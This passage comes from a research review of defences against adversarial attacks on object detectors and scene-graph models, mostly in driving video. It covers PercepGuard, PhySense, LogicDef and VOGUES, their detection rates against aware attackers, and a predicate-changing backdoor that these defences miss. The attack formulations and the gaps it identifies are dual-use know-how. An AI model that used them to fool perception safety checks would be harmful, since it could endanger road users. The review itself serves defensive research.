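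In LogicDef, an unusual scene could cause a wrong label. For example, the airplane rule applies to a photograph of a car with its engine exposed. If "airplane" is among the 15 closest classes and no strong rule supports "car", the defence changes the correct label to a wrong one. An attacker could try to exploit this by adding a false "has" relation between the car and an engine, without changing the classifier's output for the car. Yang and colleagues did not test this attack.

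### Checking movement on video

Defences for video can use the motion between frames, which a single image lacks. AdvIT (2019) checks whether a frame is consistent with that motion. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) argues that AdvIT works only against small, bounded perturbations, because an adversarial patch that works in every frame can keep the motion consistent.

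*PerceMon* (2021) instead checks video against rules that people have written. One rule requires each object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame by more than 30%. This rule can catch a box that suddenly jumps, but it would miss a cup that a detector consistently labels as a phone.

PercepGuard, the defence by Man and colleagues, checks the label as well. For every tracked object, a recurrent network predicts the class using only the position, height and width of the object's box in each frame. If the prediction differs from the detector's label, the system raises an alarm. For instance, when an attack makes the detector label a car as a person, the box is still wide and moves like a car's.

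The network needs only about five frames. On clean videos from BDD100K, a set of recordings from moving vehicles, it raised a false alarm for 5% of objects. If attacks are rare, most alarms can therefore be false. For example, if one object in 1,000 is attacked and the network detects 99% of attacks, 100,000 objects produce 99 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones.

#### Attackers who know about the check

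Man and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how PercepGuard worked and had its weights. Such an attacker minimises

‖Δ‖ + μ₁ L_label + μ₂ L_check

where Δ is the change to the video. L_label falls as the detector moves towards the false label, and L_check falls as PercepGuard moves towards the same label. An attacker who doesn't know about the check leaves out the last term.

The attacks tried to make the detector label cars as people, using patches of different sizes on frames of 416 by 416 pixels:

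| Patch size in pixels | Detected, attacker unaware | Detected, attacker aware | Undetected successes, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 99.6% | 98.7% | 0.9% |
| 40 × 40 | 100% | 90.3% | 7.8% |
| 60 × 60 | 100% | 85.7% | 12.6% |

The detection rates are shares of the successful mislabellings, while the last column is a share of all cars attacked. A larger patch gives an aware attacker more room to reshape the box to resemble a person's.

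PercepGuard did much worse when the attacker could change more than half of each frame, for example with a powerful projector, detecting only 42.4% of the successful mislabellings. The paper reports the share of undetected successes as 62.7%, but its formula gives about 51%.

Adding the speed of the camera's vehicle and the relative speed of the object raised detection to 99.4% for the largest patch. A person cannot stay a few metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 miles per hour, so speed can expose a false "person" label whatever the shape of the box. But this result comes from simulated driving and the earlier 85.7% from real recordings, so the speed data may not explain the whole difference. Detection fell to 85.3% if the attacker could also falsify the speed sensor, and to 72.7% if they could falsify the LiDAR (a laser distance sensor) as well.

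The researchers also mounted a monitor on the back of a vehicle and displayed images on it. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks, including every patch computed by an attacker who knew about the defence. These patches were only 20 by 20 pixels in the camera image, and patches of that size rarely evaded the check in the digital tests either. PercepGuard missed two attacks that displayed a picture of a person, because both vehicles were moving at only two miles per hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

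A cup and a phone would be harder to tell apart by their tracks than a car and a person. Cups and phones are both small and move with the hand that holds them, so their tracks may reveal little about their labels. PercepGuard's results therefore don't directly apply to the household objects in Action Genome.

#### Tests by other researchers

Independent results are mixed. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested PercepGuard on 147 sequences in which cars were labelled as pedestrians. PercepGuard's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.781. The paper's own defence scored between 0.812 and 0.834.

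Other attacks avoid the conflict that PercepGuard checks for. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) shifts an object's box slightly to cause a wrong prediction of where the object will go. PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes. It also detected an average of only 2.8% of the attacks on camera-based target tracking in *FlyTrap* (2025), which is below its usual false alarm rate.

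### A graph of physical evidence

*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines more kinds of evidence in a graph. Each object is a node, edges connect objects that interact, and links over time connect the same object in successive frames. The graph resembles a video scene graph, but PhySense uses it to infer labels independently of the detector.

The evidence for each object includes its estimated size in 3D, its surface texture and its behaviour, such as turning left. PhySense adds an interaction if two objects are on course to meet or are dangerously close. Even if the detector mislabels a vehicle, for example, the car behind it will still brake when it brakes. In simplified form, PhySense chooses the labels y that maximise

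Σ_k [attributes(k, y_k) + behaviour(k, y_k)] + Σ_(k,j) f_kj · w(y_k, y_j)

where f_kj is 1 if objects k and j interact, and w is a learned weight for each pair of labels. The interaction terms can favour one label for an object because of the label of another.

Across two real driving datasets and one simulated one, PhySense detected at least 99.65% of misclassified objects and recovered the correct label for at least 98.15% of them. Its false alarm rate was at most 5.2%. In the same study, PercepGuard detected 95.9% of the attacks but raised false alarms for 23.3% of correctly labelled objects, more than the 5% its developers reported.

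Some of PhySense's error rates are inconsistent with each other. On one of the real datasets, the paper reports that between 5% and 6% of misclassified objects still had a wrong label after the check, but the share of correct labels it reports for the same data implies a rate below 2%.

Yu and colleagues also removed one kind of evidence at a time and retrained the system:

| Evidence removed | Correct labels recovered |
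|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| Interactions | 88.6% |
| Texture | 87.0% |
| Behaviour | 83.3% |
| Size | 70.2% |

Interactions between objects clearly helped, but they mattered least of the four. Size mattered most, perhaps because the test had only five classes, including some as different in size as pedestrians and buses. Size would be less useful for telling similar-sized objects apart, and Yu and colleagues found that PhySense mainly confused cars with trucks.

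PhySense took 0.037 seconds per input on average. Yu and colleagues tested it against attackers who knew about the defence. They conclude that combining several kinds of evidence makes attacks considerably harder, but call it "not bulletproof".

In *VOGUES*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) describe a related defence that compares a tracked object with its estimated components, for example by checking that something labelled as a person has a person's body parts. They report that attackers who adapt to the defence need perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on trackers.

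The defences therefore differ in how much their results reveal about a determined attacker:

| Defence | Tested on | Tested against an attacker who knew the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues' language model | still images | no |
| LogicDef | still images | no |
| PercepGuard | video | yes, with 42% to 99% detected using the camera alone |
| PhySense | video | yes, described as harder to attack but not secure |
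| VOGUES | video | yes, with 30 times stronger perturbations needed |

RobustDet, the detector defence that Li and colleagues re-tested, failed almost completely against an adapted attack. Yin and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the detector, but the attacker did not try to keep the language model's score high. LogicDef's attacker targeted only the classifier.

Much of the relevant work from 2025 and 2026 seems to concern new attacks. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) describes an attack that covers an object with matching background from earlier frames. The altered video looks consistent over time, and existing tamper detectors classified frames almost at random. The paper recommends checking that a video is intact over time and comparing data from different sensors. A second sensor could detect an object where the video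 shows an empty road, whereas a check on the remaining objects would probably miss it.

### False relations between correct objects

None of these defences checks whether a predicate is true. Chang and colleagues' backdoor, for example, changes predicates but not objects. If the trigger leaves the detector's output unchanged, Yin and colleagues' language model scores the same sentence and PercepGuard receives the same labels and tracks, so neither can detect the trigger. PhySense infers interactions from the objects' movements and does not compare them with the predicates in a separate scene graph.

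LogicDef uses predicates only as evidence for checking object labels. A false predicate could therefore go unnoticed or, if it satisfies a rule's conditions, lead LogicDef to change a correct label.

Checking the predicate itself would require evidence from outside the relation classifier. In video, some of it could come from object tracks. A cup that someone is holding should move with their hand, so "holding" would be doubtful if the hand moved across the room while the cup stayed on the table. The check would need the hand's position, because the person's bounding box may overlap the cup even when they are not touching it.

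Such a check would work best for relations that involve contact or movement. If the hand and the cup are both still, "holding" and "touching" can produce the same tracks, and "looking at" may not affect the tracks. An attacker who can alter the boxes could also make the cup appear to follow the hand. A useful test would therefore perturb the detector and the relation classifier together, and count both the false relations the check removes and the true ones it rejects.
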